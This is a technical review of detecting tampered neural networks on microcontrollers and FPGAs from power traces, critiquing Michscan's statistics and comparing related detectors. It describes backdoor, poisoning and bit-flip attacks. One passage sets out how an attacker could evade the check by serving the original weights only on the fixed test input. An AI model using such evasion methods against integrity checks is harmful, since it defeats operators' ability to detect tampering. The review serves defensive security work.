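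Supply voltage affects the trace because the current that charges a chip's gates is proportional to it. If an ageing battery's voltage drops from 3 to 2.9 volts, the imaginary chip's current falls from 3 to 2.9 milliamperes, and the reading across a 10-ohm shunt falls from 30 to 29 millivolts, which is enough to cause a false alarm. *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability* (2024) showed that the signal-to-noise ratio on an ATmega328 also varied with supply voltage, even within the chip's specified range of 1.8 to 5.5 volts.

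The electrical properties of transistors also drift with use. *Exploring the Effect of Device Aging on Static Power Analysis Attacks* measured chips made with a 65-nanometre process and found that this ageing reduced the information an attacker could extract from their static power. The experiments did not cover switching power, which most checks rely on, but they give reason to doubt that a reference from a new chip stays accurate for years.

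Maji and colleagues write that other parts of a chip can affect the trace significantly, including interrupt controllers, serial interfaces and data converters. On a data-centre GPU, further factors affect the trace, such as a clock frequency that changes with the workload.

A checker can cancel some of this variation by comparing traces with Pearson's correlation, which is unaffected by a uniform shift or scaling of the trace. This removes much of the effect of a lower supply voltage, but not the effect of a burst of timer activity or a temperature change that affects some parts of the chip more than others.

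Changes between sessions also limit what averaging can achieve. Suppose that conditions shift the average reading on Mooney's microcontroller by a random amount in each session, with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt. With 100 traces per session, the difference between two session averages has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1² + 1.63²/100)) ≈ 1.43 millivolts

The 6-millivolt effect of one extra flipped bit is then only about 4.2 standard deviations from zero, instead of 26. Recording more traces in the same two sessions barely helps, because the shift between the sessions remains. Spreading the reference over 25 sessions would raise the figure to about 5.8. A good reference therefore needs recordings from many days and conditions.

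Drift can also make an experiment look better than it is. If researchers record the original model in the morning and the altered model in the afternoon, a test may separate the two sets by temperature alone. They can avoid this by alternating between the models, or by checking that two sessions with the original model match as closely as they should.

### References that include the alteration

A matching trace is evidence that the device runs the same model as when the checker recorded the reference, but not that the model was sound at that time. If an attacker had already altered the model, the checker recorded the reference from the altered version, and every later trace of that version will match.

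The reference trace can easily come from a model that already has a backdoor if someone else supplied the model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the network and the user downloads it or buys it as a service. Retraining the network before recording the reference may not remove the backdoor. When the researchers retrained backdoored networks from scratch on a new set of images, the backdoors in the weights disappeared, but the one in the architecture still reduced accuracy to chance when the trigger was present.

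Paul and Zuzak assume that a licensed model is clean immediately after purchase, and suggest audit trails and digital signatures to support this. A signature can show that the file came from the owner and hasn't been altered since, but it can't rule out a backdoor that the owner put there. The user can check for later changes without the owner's help, but still has to trust the model as supplied. Paul and Zuzak's claim that their method needs no trust in the owner is therefore true only of changes made after the purchase.

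Other checks that compare a model with a reference have the same weakness. The customer in He and colleagues' scheme needs a correct copy of the model, as does anyone who compares cryptographic hashes of the file. But power checks need new references more often. A file's hash is the same on every device, whereas Paul and Zuzak require a new reference recording for each device and after every authorised change to the model. Each new recording gives an attacker another chance to get an alteration into the reference.

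### When the trace changes but the model has not

The four premises explain why a changed model should change the trace, but a checker cannot use them to conclude from a changed trace that the model has changed. As Paul and Zuzak acknowledge, component failures and environmental changes can also set off the alarm, and their method cannot identify the cause.

Even a low false-alarm rate can leave most alarms false if alterations are rare. Suppose someone has altered the model in one of every 10,000 checks, the checker always detects it, and an unaltered model sets off a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. On average, 10,000 checks will produce one true alarm and about ten false ones, so about 1 in 11 alarms will be true.

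An attack can also change the trace without changing the stored model. According to Breier and colleagues, an electromagnetic pulse can flip bits in memory or make the processor skip an instruction. Flipping a bit in a stored weight changes the model until someone restores it. Skipping an instruction can corrupt one inference and alter its trace, but it leaves the weights and code in memory unchanged.

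## Checking a model against recorded traces: the Michscan experiment

Michscan checks a neural network on a microcontroller by comparing new power traces with recordings of the original model. Paul and Zuzak tested it on four small networks with three kinds of alteration. With five traces per check, it detected every altered model and raised no false alarms. These results are direct evidence that power can reveal a changed model, but some of the statistics don't fit the method as described, and it is unclear what physical difference the detector responds to.

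### A model the user cannot inspect

The method is meant for someone who licenses a model as a black box. The user can run the model and see its answers but can't read its weights, because the owner wants to prevent copying. The user therefore can't compare a hash of the weight file with the original.

Other checks need the owner's help. An owner can embed a fragile watermark that any retraining destroys, but this means modifying the model's weights. Paul and Zuzak also discuss AID, which uses test inputs close to the boundary between two categories, where a small change to the model is likely to change its answer. Finding these inputs requires the weights, and the inputs reveal something about where the boundary lies, so an owner may refuse to provide them. A dishonest owner could also choose inputs that hide an alteration.

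Michscan assumes that the attacker reaches the device, either physically or over a network, only after the user has deployed it, and then changes the model's parameters or architecture. The user owns the hardware, so they can insert a resistor and record power. The device runs only the neural network.

### From 500 clean traces to a decision

The test device was an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 core. Paul and Zuzak recorded its power draw across a 10-ohm shunt at 96 million samples a second, with trigger signals around each layer. A user who can't modify the program to add these signals could start recording when the input arrives or search a longer trace for a recognisable pattern, but Paul and Zuzak tested neither method.

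Before deployment, the user prepares the reference:

1. Pick one input at random and use it for every recording.
2. Run the clean model on that input 500 times and record the power.
3. Find the strongest regular frequency in the traces, apart from the constant part. On this chip it was 225 kHz.
4. Remove everything more than 1% away from that frequency.
5. Pick one of the filtered traces at random as the reference.
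6. Calculate Pearson's correlation between the reference and each of the other 499 traces. These 499 values are the clean sample.

To check the model later, the user runs it on the same input five times, filters the traces and correlates each with the reference. A statistical test then compares the five new correlations with the 499 clean ones.

Paul and Zuzak used the filter to reduce noise. In a preliminary experiment, they compared a clean image classifier with a version they had altered by training it on wrong labels. Single unfiltered traces of both versions had correlations near zero with a clean trace, so the two versions could not be distinguished. Averaging 150 traces of each version produced a clear gap between their correlations, but a check that needs 150 runs is slow. Filtering produced a gap even with single traces.

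When a single trace serves as the reference, its noise affects every later comparison. If the signal and the noise in a filtered trace have equal variance, two clean traces correlate at about 0.5, whereas a clean trace would correlate at about 0.71 with a noise-free reference. Using the average of the 500 traces as the reference would bring the correlation close to 0.71 without any extra recordings.

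### The Mann–Whitney U-test

The Mann–Whitney U-test compares two groups of numbers by their ranks. Paul and Zuzak chose it because they did not know how the correlations were distributed, and the t-test assumes that they are roughly normal. The analyst sorts all the numbers from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks of the first group to get R₁, and calculates

U₁ = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R₁

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. U₁ is the number of pairs, one number from each group, in which the number from the second group is higher. The corresponding U₂ counts the pairs that go the other way, so the two add up to n₁n₂.

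Suppose three new traces have correlations of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.91 with the reference, and five clean traces have 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.97. Ranked from lowest to highest, the new values are 1st, 2nd and 4th, so their rank sum R₁ is 7 and U₁ is 15 + 6 − 7 = 14. The clean value is higher in 14 of the 15 pairs of new and clean traces, and lower in the remaining pair, so U₂ is 1.

If the two groups came from the same distribution, the new values would be equally likely to occupy any three of the eight ranks. There are 56 ways to choose three ranks from eight, and two of them give a rank sum of 7 or less. Two more are equally extreme in the other direction. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, is therefore 4/56, or about 0.07.

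Paul and Zuzak describe the p-value as the probability that the two samples come from distributions with the same median, but it is the probability of seeing samples at least this different if the model is clean. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ does not mean that the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how common alterations are.

The Mann-Whitney U test is not strictly a comparison of medians. Shier (2004), in *The Mann-Whitney U Test*, notes that it assumes the two distributions have similar shapes, and LIMSWiki's *Mann-Whitney U test* states that without such an assumption the result can be significant even when the medians are identical. This matters little to a checker looking for any difference. A bigger problem is that the test can miss a change in spread. If three of the five new correlations were far below every clean value and two were far above,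 the result would not be significant.

### Four networks and three kinds of alteration

The four networks came from a benchmark for small devices. One recognises spoken keywords, one classifies images for a task called Visual Wake Words, one (ResNet-20) sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and one recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST. Paul and Zuzak made 100 altered versions of each network for each kind of alteration:

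- **BadNets** is a backdoor attack. They added a trigger covering 1% of the input to 20% of the training examples in one category, then retrained the whole network. Nearly all its weights changed.
- **Poisoning** used wrongly labelled examples to retrain the last layer only.
- **The bit-flip attack** is an algorithm that searches for the bits that do most damage. They used it to choose and alter four parameters in the last layer. They made the changes in software instead of disturbing the chip's memory.

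The poisoned and bit-flipped models were the harder cases, because only their last layer differed from the original.

With either five or ten traces of the last layer, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and flagged none of the 400 clean cases.

In another experiment, Paul and Zuzak altered the second convolutional layer of the MNIST network. They changed the whole layer in 100 versions, one parameter in another 100, and a single bit in a final 100. Michscan detected all 300 from the traces of that layer, and also from the traces of the later layers. The p-values were lower at deeper layers, though only one of the later layers, a fully connected one, has weights.

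They also conclude that the p-value shows how severe an alteration is, because larger changes gave much smaller p-values. The p-value can track severity only while the new and clean correlations overlap. Once all five new correlations lie below all 499 clean ones, it cannot fall any further, however much more of the model changes.

### The smallest possible p-value

Paul and Zuzak give the alarm threshold as 10⁻⁵ in some places and 10⁻⁵ per cent, a hundred times lower, in others. Whether five traces can produce a result as low as either threshold depends on how the analyst calculates the p-value.

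The exact method counts arrangements of ranks, as in the small example. There are about 2.66 × 10¹¹ ways to choose five ranks from 504. Only one puts all five new correlations at the bottom and one puts them all at the top, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 / (2.66 × 10¹¹), or about 7.5 × 10⁻¹².

The usual shortcut treats U as normally distributed and calculates

z = (U − n₁n₂/2) / √(n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12)

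For 5 and 499 traces, U can range from 0 to 2,495, with a mean of 1,247.5 and a standard deviation of about 324. Even complete separation puts U only 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a p-value of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ under the normal approximation. With this approximation, Michscan could never raise an alarm from five traces.

| New traces | Smallest exact p-value | Smallest p-value from the shortcut |
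|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 6.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The five-trace results therefore require the exact method. Paul and Zuzak don't say which method or software they used, but their software may have used the exact method by default. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, does so when either group has eight or fewer values and there are no ties. Anyone who repeats the experiment with software that always uses the shortcut will detect nothing with five traces.

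The exact method also shows how large a difference the test needs. With five new traces, p falls below 10⁻⁵ when the smaller of U₁ and U₂ is 105 or less. In the usual case, where an alteration lowers the correlations, this means that an average of at most 21 clean values, about 4% of the clean sample, can lie below each new value.

### What 400 clean cases show about false alarms

A threshold of 10⁻⁵ limits false alarms to one in 100,000 checks only if new traces of the clean model come from the same distribution as the 499 reference traces.

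The experiment cannot confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 10⁻⁵. If the true rate is q, the probability of no false alarms in 400 independent checks is (1 − q)⁴⁰⁰. This is 5% when q is about 0.75%, so the result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence but does not rule out lower ones. A device that checks itself every hour would have a false alarm about every five and a half days at a rate of 0.75%, and about every 11 years at a rate of 10⁻⁵. To show directly that the rate is below 10⁻⁵, the experimenters would need about 300,000 clean checks without an alarm.

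The 400 clean cases are also less varied than the 1,200 altered ones. Each network has only one clean version, so the clean cases are repeated recordings of the same four models. They don't show how well the method works on other chips or under other conditions.

The same calculation applies to missed alterations. Detecting all 100 examples of one kind of alteration in one network is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%. Pooling all 1,200 detections would lower this limit to 0.25%, but only for a similar mixture of alterations, which an attacker would not choose.

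### The results with three traces

Paul and Zuzak also tried the method with only three traces per check. The table gives the number of alarms in each set of 100 cases, calculated from the correct classifications they report:

| Network | BadNets | Poisoning | Four altered parameters | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 78 | 43 | 16 | 77 |
| Visual Wake Words | 61 | 52 | 27 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84 | 77 | 15 | 54 |
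| MNIST | 59 | 47 | 9 | 26 |

The method unsurprisingly missed more alterations with three traces. For p to fall below 10⁻⁵, U must then be 12 or less, so the new correlations must lie, on average, within about the lowest 1% of the clean sample. A moderate change could meet the five-trace requirement nearly every time but the three-trace requirement only rarely.

The false alarms are much harder to explain. Three clean traces should set off the alarm less than once in 100,000 checks, but it went off in 205 of the 400 clean cases. In every network, clean models also set it off more often than models with four altered parameters, the opposite of what should happen if the alarm responds to a difference from the clean model.

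Paul and Zuzak attribute the poor results to the sample size. They cite Nachar's 2008 tutorial *The Mann‐Whitney U* for the rule that each group needs at least five values. However, the exact method is also valid for smaller groups. It misses more real differences when there are few values, but its false alarm rate stays within the threshold.

Other explanations don't work well either. The shortcut would have raised no alarms with three traces, because its p-value cannot fall below 0.0028 with that number. If the chip had warmed up since the reference recording, the clean traces would have shifted, and checks with five and ten traces should have failed even more often. The three-trace results must come from a different threshold, a different calculation or a mistake. This does not refute the results with five and ten traces, but it is a reason to seek the raw data or an independent repeat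 before relying on them.

### What passes through the filter

A filter at 225 kHz ±1% passes a band 4.5 kHz wide. It therefore takes roughly 1/4,500 of a second, or 222 microseconds, to respond to a change, and it blurs together everything that happens within that time. Paul and Zuzak don't give the chip's clock speed, but 222 microseconds is 16,000 clock cycles at 72 MHz, the highest speed the chip supports, and nearly 1,800 at 8 MHz.

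The filter therefore discards most of the detail that smart card researchers used to recover keys. One millisecond of recording contains 96,000 samples, but a band 4.5 kHz wide can carry only about nine independent numbers in that time. The detector can respond only to a slow pattern produced by thousands of instructions, not to the power of any single multiplication.

An isolated disturbance lasting one clock cycle spreads its energy over the whole frequency range of the recording, up to 48 MHz. The filter passes about one part in 10,700 of that energy. If the noise is also evenly spread, the disturbance becomes about 100 times smaller relative to the noise than in a measurement taken at exactly the right moment. On the microcontroller in Mooney's lecture, one extra flipped bit moved the voltage by 3.7 standard deviations of the noise. After a filter like this, it would move the result by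 about 0.04 standard deviations.

The effects of flipped bits add up, but altering four weights may still change the traces too little for reliable detection. Suppose that the last layer has 64 inputs and that each altered weight changes the running sum for about half of the 64 steps, giving around 130 altered steps. If each differs by one bit and the effects add up like independent contributions, the total is about 0.4 standard deviations per trace. To set off the alarm nearly every time, five traces would have to differ by about three standard deviations. This estimate uses a noise level from another chip, and several bits could differ at each step, but it is low enough to make 400 detections out of 400 surprising.

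Timing is another possibility. A narrow filter turns any signal into something like a sine wave, and over a short recording the correlation between two sine waves of the same frequency depends only on how far one lags behind the other. If the lag is Δt and the frequency is f, then

r = cos(2πfΔt)

At 72 MHz, one period of a 225 kHz wave lasts 320 clock cycles. If an alteration delayed the whole pattern by 10 cycles, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.98. A delay of 40 cycles would reduce it to 0.71, and a delay of 80 cycles to zero. A small change in control flow can therefore have a much larger effect than a few flipped bits. The trigger restarts the recording at each layer, so only delays within that layer affect the correlation.

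This also suggests why filtering helped so much. Two unfiltered traces of the same model on the same input should look alike on a simple chip, so correlations near zero suggest either very heavy noise or poor alignment. An alignment error of ten samples can ruin the match between peaks one clock cycle wide, but lowers the correlation between two 225 kHz waves only to about 0.99.

However, timing does not easily explain the changes in the last layer. The Cortex-M4 takes the same time to multiply integers whatever their values, so four new weights should cause little delay unless the software branches on the results.

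### Where the 225 kHz signal comes from

Paul and Zuzak attribute the 225 kHz peak to the chip's computation because random noise would not recur at the same frequency in every trace. But interference can also be regular, since many power supplies switch on and off at a fixed rate of this order of magnitude, and a timer on the board can produce a steady signal.

The results are some evidence that the signal is related to the program. If the signal came from a power supply that ran independently of the trigger, it would start at a random point in its cycle in each trace. The correlations would then scatter between −1 and 1 for both clean and altered models, and the test could not separate them.

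A repeating loop is one possible source. At 72 MHz, a loop that takes 320 cycles repeats 225,000 times a second. Computing an output from 64 inputs would take 320 cycles if each multiply-accumulate took five. But the loops in layers of different sizes should repeat at different rates, and Paul and Zuzak used the same frequency for all four networks.

The frequency also differed between their own experiments. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), a later study of manipulated inputs, used the same type of chip and the same size of resistor but found the peak at 26.25 MHz, exactly a quarter of its sampling rate of 105 million samples a second. A peak there could come from the chip's clock, if the equipment takes exactly four samples per cycle, or from the digitiser itself. A user who picks the strongest regular frequency, as instructed, may therefore get a signal that has little to do with the model.

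### Differences other than the weights

The experimenters had to load each altered model onto the chip. If they compiled a new program for each one, the code or the tables of weights could have moved to different memory addresses, which might have changed the timing or the values on the address bus. The temperature could also have drifted between recordings. Paul and Zuzak don't describe the order of the recordings or how they loaded the models.

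The first convolutional layer serves as a control in the experiment on the MNIST network. It was the same in every altered version and received the same input, so its traces should have passed. A difference in temperature or memory layout would probably have caused detections there as well. Paul and Zuzak report detections in the altered layer and the layers after it. This suggests that the first layer passed, which is evidence that such differences didn't cause the detections. They don't say how many of the 300 first-layer checks passed.

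Detecting all 100 single-bit changes is still remarkable, particularly in the last layer, because even a changed value that gets past ReLU and rounding has to produce a visible effect in a band 4.5 kHz wide.

Experimenters could settle much of this by reloading the clean model between altered ones and checking that it still passes. They could also move the weights to a new address without changing them, or repeat the analysis with wider filters. If the detector responds to the weights, a wider filter should show the difference in the trace where the program uses the altered weights.

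### Other devices and conditions

At one inference per second, recording the 500 inferences for one device's reference would take a little over eight minutes. Recording a separate reference for each of 10,000 devices would take about 58 days on a single set of equipment. A manufacturer could record many devices at once, or try sharing one reference across devices, which Paul and Zuzak did not test.

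The Michscan experiment also did not test how long a reference remains valid. The 499 clean traces are supposed to capture benign variation, but if the user records them all in a few minutes at room temperature, they contain very little of the variation a device will undergo outdoors or over several years.

If a cold morning lowers all five new correlations by three standard deviations of the clean sample, the test treats them as five independent pieces of evidence and will usually raise an alarm. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that drift can cause false alarms and recommend recording a new reference periodically.

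An attacker who learns the fixed input could also evade the check by adding code that runs the original model on that input and the altered model on all others. This takes little memory if only the last layer has changed, because the original weights of a layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs fit into 640 bytes. The extra comparison would lengthen the program, but a checker who records only the last layer would not see it. The attack would be harder if the checker kept the input secret, or recorded references for many inputs and chose one at random each time. The experiment did not include an attacker who knew about the check.

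No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, and the closest related work has somewhat different aims. Aknesil, Dubrova and colleagues (2025) used power traces, together with a network's predictions and probability scores, to recognise cloned networks, and compared how well each measure worked. In a doctoral thesis, Meyers (2026) studied neural network accelerators on FPGAs and concluded that their power leakage is both a security risk and a useful source of information. Neither tested Michscan's filter, threshold or false-alarm rate on a microcontroller.

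## Telling a changed model from a changed input, a fault or a different device

An alarm from a power check shows that two sets of traces differ, but not why. Paul and Zuzak kept the chip and the input the same while they altered the model, so a difference could be attributed to the model. In ordinary use, inputs change constantly, hardware develops faults, and a company may run one model on thousands of chips. A new input, a fault or a different chip can each change a trace as much as an altered weight does.

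Here, a detector is specific if its alarm identifies the cause. (Statisticians use the word differently, for the share of clean cases that a test passes.) Specificity depends on what the experimenter holds fixed:

| Held fixed | Allowed to vary | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and input | Model | An altered model |
| Chip and model | Input | An unusual input |
| Model and input | Chip | Manufacturing differences |

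Each row assumes that the temperature, supply voltage and measuring equipment also stay the same, and that the hardware works properly.

In the five-line neuron program, one alarm can have several causes. The third weight is 3 and the third input is 1, so their product is 3. Changing the weight to 6 makes the product 6, but so does changing the input to 2, and a faulty multiplier could output 6 with neither changed. The program then continues with the same numbers in all three cases, so they can be distinguished only during the few clock cycles in which the chip fetches and multiplies the two values.

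### Measuring voltage from inside the chip

Many experiments on these other causes use FPGAs, where an experimenter can build a voltage sensor from the chip's own logic instead of attaching a resistor and an oscilloscope. The usual sensor is a time-to-digital converter. It relies on the fact that logic gates slow down when the supply voltage drops. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, describes how it works:

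1. A clock signal passes through an adjustable initial delay and enters a long chain of identical elements, called a delay line.
2. A fixed time later, registers along the line record how far the signal has travelled. Each register holds a 1 if the signal has reached it and a 0 if not.
3. A circuit counts the 1s, and this count is the reading. When the accelerator draws more current, the voltage drops, the signal travels less far and the count falls.

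Suppose each element of the delay line takes 20 picoseconds, the initial delay is 4,360 picoseconds, and the registers record after 5,000 picoseconds. The signal then has 640 picoseconds to travel along the line and passes 32 elements. If the voltage drops by 1%, every delay grows by about 1%, and the signal passes only 29 elements. Without the initial delay, if the registers recorded after 640 picoseconds, the same drop would reduce the count only from 32 to 31. The long initial delay makes the sensor more sensitive because the voltage affects the signal along its whole path, while registers are needed only at the end of that path.

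The sensor needs calibration because its reading doesn't change with voltage if the signal stops before the line or runs past its end. Calibration usually aims for a reading near half the line's length, which leaves room for changes in both directions. Meyers also used routing delay sensors, which replace the line with many wires of slightly different lengths.

### Recognising which model is running

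Power traces could help to identify clones, the unauthorised copies of networks that Aknesil and colleagues studied, when a copy gives poor answers. In Jap and colleagues' simulation, one rebuilt network had the right architecture but so many wrong weights that its answers were no better than chance. It would be hard to tell from those answers where the network came from, but the layout of its power trace would still resemble the original's. An independently trained network with the same architecture would also produce a trace with a similar layout, so this resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying.

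Meyers developed a fingerprint that distinguishes networks with the same architecture. Someone who knows the weights computes a set of test images, called challenges, that should draw either very high or very low power on the network in question. The calculation estimates the power of a binary network as

P(x) = Σ (‖Wx‖₁ + ‖φ(Wx)‖₁)

The sum runs over the layers. W holds a layer's weights, x is its input and φ is its activation function. The bars denote the sum of the absolute values, so the estimate rises with the size of the neurons' totals and with the number of active neurons.

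Suppose that one neuron has weights 1, 1 and −1, and another has 1, −1 and 1. The input (1, 1, 0) gives the first neuron a total of 2 and the second a total of 0, while (1, 0, 1) gives them 0 and 2. The first neuron should therefore draw more power on the first input than on the second, and the second neuron should do the reverse.

Ordinary images don't work as challenges. When Meyers used the digits with the highest and lowest estimated power, the measurements did not identify the right network. Networks trained on the same data tend to respond similarly to that data, but training does little to determine how they respond to very different images. The algorithm therefore searches for challenges that differ from the training data and from one another, and that form two groups with widely separated power.

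Meyers tested five fully connected and five convolutional networks on two FPGA boards, using 128 challenges for each network and averaging 20 runs per challenge. The match rate was the share of challenges whose power fell on the expected side of a boundary. It ranged from 91% to 100% for the right network and from 38% to 70% for the wrong ones. A threshold of 90% gave no errors in 200 comparisons. Meyers chose it after seeing the results, but any threshold from 71% to 91% would have worked equally well.

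The fingerprint can identify which network a device is running. Meyers presents it as a tool for finding modified models, but these results don't show that it can detect a small change. The networks in the test differed throughout because each started training from different random weights. If someone changed only four of the roughly 59,000 weights in one of the fully connected networks, the altered copy would probably draw nearly the same total power on almost every challenge and pass as the original.

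### Recognising an unusual input

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong answer. The model itself is unchanged. Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023), in *EMShepherd*, built an early side-channel detector for such inputs, using an electromagnetic probe instead of a power measurement. They ran a small classifier of clothing pictures on an FPGA accelerator. Their detector works in four steps:

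1. Split the trace into segments and keep the frequencies around the accelerator's 150 MHz clock.
2. For each segment, use a neural network to guess what kind of clothing the picture shows.
3. Combine the scores from all the segments and look up the category that the accelerator itself reported.
4. Raise an alarm if the scores are unusual for that category.

If an attacker alters a picture of a sandal so that the accelerator labels it "trouser", much of the computation still resembles that for a sandal, so the power trace doesn't match the label. Ding and colleagues trained their detector only on ordinary pictures, so it didn't need examples of attacks.

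With the threshold set to give false alarms on 10% of ordinary pictures, the detector caught an average of 91% of adversarial pictures from one attack algorithm and 94% from another across the ten categories. Nearly all the misses were pictures altered to pass as T-shirts, coats or shirts, for which detection rates were as low as 66%. The accelerator's model often confuses these categories. It also misclassifies about 9% of ordinary pictures, and these errors can make the trace and the label disagree just as an attack does.

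In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak used power analysis to look for altered inputs to a fixed model. They tested the method on two microcontrollers, using three attack algorithms and three small benchmark networks. Their other method, Michscan, which they tested on the same type of chip, looks for an altered model when the input is fixed. If both the model and the input can vary, an alarm from either method does not show which one changed.

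Yan, Qiu and Zhang, in *UniGuard*, tried to identify the cause directly. They put a time-to-digital converter next to NVDLA, the open-source accelerator that Gupta and colleagues attacked, and trained a neural network to sort traces into four classes. For the MNIST digits they generated 400 networks with between 2 and 18 layers, and for CIFAR-10 they used ResNets. The table shows how often the detector chose the correct class:

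| Class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial example | 68.6% | 88.5% |
| Backdoor attack | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Model extraction query | 92.0% | 70.2% |

In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs to a model and uses its answers to build a copy. Some extraction methods create their inputs with the same algorithms as adversarial attacks, so Yan and colleagues also merged the extraction and adversarial classes. This raised overall accuracy from 87.9% to 94.0% on MNIST and from 89.4% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of about 4% for the merged class. A trace can show that an input is unusual but not why the attacker sent it, because the attacker's purpose is not a physical property of the computation.

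The backdoor class has a similar problem. A backdoor attack involves both an altered model and an input that contains the trigger. To tell which of them the detector responds to, an experimenter would have to record the backdoored model on ordinary images and the clean model on images with the trigger. Yan and colleagues don't describe such a comparison. They also split the traces at random, 90% for training and 10% for testing, so the same networks may appear in both sets.

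On attacks absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 83.1% for a new backdoor trigger and 62.6% for new adversarial and extraction methods. Yan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who adjusts an input over 65,536 queries to make its trace look normal. The attacker almost never succeeded, but could change the input by only 1/255 of the full brightness range. One of the original attacks changed inputs by up to half the range, so the simulation is weak evidence about attackers who can make larger changes.

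### Inputs unlike the training data

An input can be unusual without any attacker, as when a camera is dirty or a digit classifier receives a photograph. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and models often give confident wrong answers to them. Meyers built a detector that compares power use during inference with thresholds learned from familiar images. For the digit classifier, the lowest sensor reading in the trace was enough for this comparison.

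Meyers set the thresholds so that 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm, and compared the results with five methods that use the model's outputs. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each approach missed:

| Model trained on | Unfamiliar images | Power | Best output method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 31% | 54% |
| Digits | Corrupted digits | 67% | 86% |
| Traffic signs | House numbers | 59% | 67% |
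| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 68% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 78% | 48% |
| Any of these | Random noise | 0% | 38–56% |

The power method missed fewer images in every test on digits and traffic signs, but more in two of the four tests on CIFAR-10. Meyers claims without this qualification, in the conference summary *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, that the method outperforms the best existing detectors for such networks. Even on digits, where it did better, it missed two-thirds of the corrupted images, which are the closest to what a dirty camera would produce.

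The detection logic used only 0.03% of the FPGA's lookup tables, the small memories that implement logic functions. The sensors and detection logic together accounted for about 24% of the power, largely because the sensors ran at four times the accelerator's clock frequency. The detector can raise an alarm before inference finishes, whereas methods that use the outputs must wait for them.

This accelerator also keeps its internal values after each inference, so each trace depends on both the previous image and the current one. Meyers set the thresholds from pairs of familiar images, so a familiar image that follows an unfamiliar one may also look abnormal. A check that uses a fixed input must also fix the input before it. The fingerprint test did this by running the same low-power image before each challenge.

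### Faults in weights and logic

Radiation, ageing and unstable voltage can flip bits in memory or damage logic. Meyers and colleagues trained a detector for such faults in binary networks, where flipping a bit changes a weight from 1 to −1 or back. The detector divides each trace into short windows, adds up the sensor readings in each, and compares every sum with a learned threshold. It then combines the results from all the windows in a weighted vote.

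One inference is often not enough, so the detector combines several. In an example from Meyers, the detector recognises 95% of faults from a single inference but raises a false alarm 36% of the time. If it requires at least 9 alarms in 11 inferences and its errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.3% and the detection rate rises to about 98%. But a change in temperature affects all 11 inferences. If it raised the single-inference false-alarm rate to 80%, the same rule would give a false alarm about 62% of the time.

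The detector needed 43 inferences, or 1.4 seconds at 30 images a second, to reliably detect flips in 1% of the weights (about 3,300) of a fully connected digit classifier. When 10% were flipped, it needed three. In a larger network that recognises traffic signs, it couldn't detect flips in 1% of the weights in an acceptable time, but those flips reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Detecting flips in 2% took between 271 and 563 inferences. The detection logic used about 0.1% of the smaller FPGA's lookup tables, and four sensors used another 3.9%, though Meyers considers one sensor sufficient.

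Meyers simulated the memory faults by editing the weight files and writing them back to the accelerator, which is also how an attacker might alter a model. The experiment is therefore evidence that power can reveal changed weights on an FPGA, at least when thousands have changed. The detector can't distinguish an accident from an attack, however, because both leave the same bits in memory.

The detector also recognised stuck-at faults, in which the output of a neuron stays at 0 or 1, although its training data contained only flipped weights. Detecting these faults took between 3 and 55 inferences on the digit classifiers. Detecting both kinds of fault is useful for safety, because the operator needs to know about either. But it makes the alarm less specific, because either a changed model or faulty hardware running an intact model can trigger it.

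### Moving to another chip

Chips of the same design differ slightly, even within a batch, because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. Suppose the sensor on one chip reads 32 at low power and 28 at high power, while the sensor on another reads 35 and 31. A threshold of 30 works on the first chip but classifies both readings from the second as low power. Setting a separate threshold for each chip, halfway between its two readings, gives 30 for the first and 33 for the second and works on both.

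Even moving a sensor on a single chip can make a trained detector much less accurate. When Yan and colleagues moved their sensor to three other places on the FPGA, the detector's accuracy dropped from 94% to between 41% and 48%. Adding some traces from each place to the training data raised accuracy to 70%, 75% and 91%. Traces from several chips might help in the same way, but Yan and colleagues describe only one board.

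Michscan avoids the problem of variation between chips by recording a separate reference for each one. Meyers's fingerprint needs no reference traces because it computes the challenges from the weights. At about 20°C, the right fully connected network led the closest wrong one by an average of 46 percentage points on one board and 45 on the other. On the second board, the lead stayed between 43 and 45 points from 0°C to 45°C. Comparing two boards at about the same temperature, then one board across a range of temperatures, separates the effect of the chip from that of temperature. However, two boards are too few to show how much results would vary across thousands, and a licensed user who can't read the weights can't compute the challenges.

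Meyers also trained classifiers to recover how an accelerator shares its hardware between neurons, and reports 98% to 100% accuracy when they were trained on one board and tested on another. That task requires recognising large, repeating patterns in the trace. A detector for a few altered weights has to pick up much smaller differences, which variation between chips could more easily hide. The fault detector ran on two types of board, but with different networks on each, so the experiment shows that the method works on both types but doesn't test whether a detector trained on one would work on the other.

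### Finding the cause of an alarm

After an alarm, an operator can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. Run the reference input again on the same chip, after the same preceding input. If the trace now matches the reference, the alarm probably came from an unusual input or a brief disturbance.
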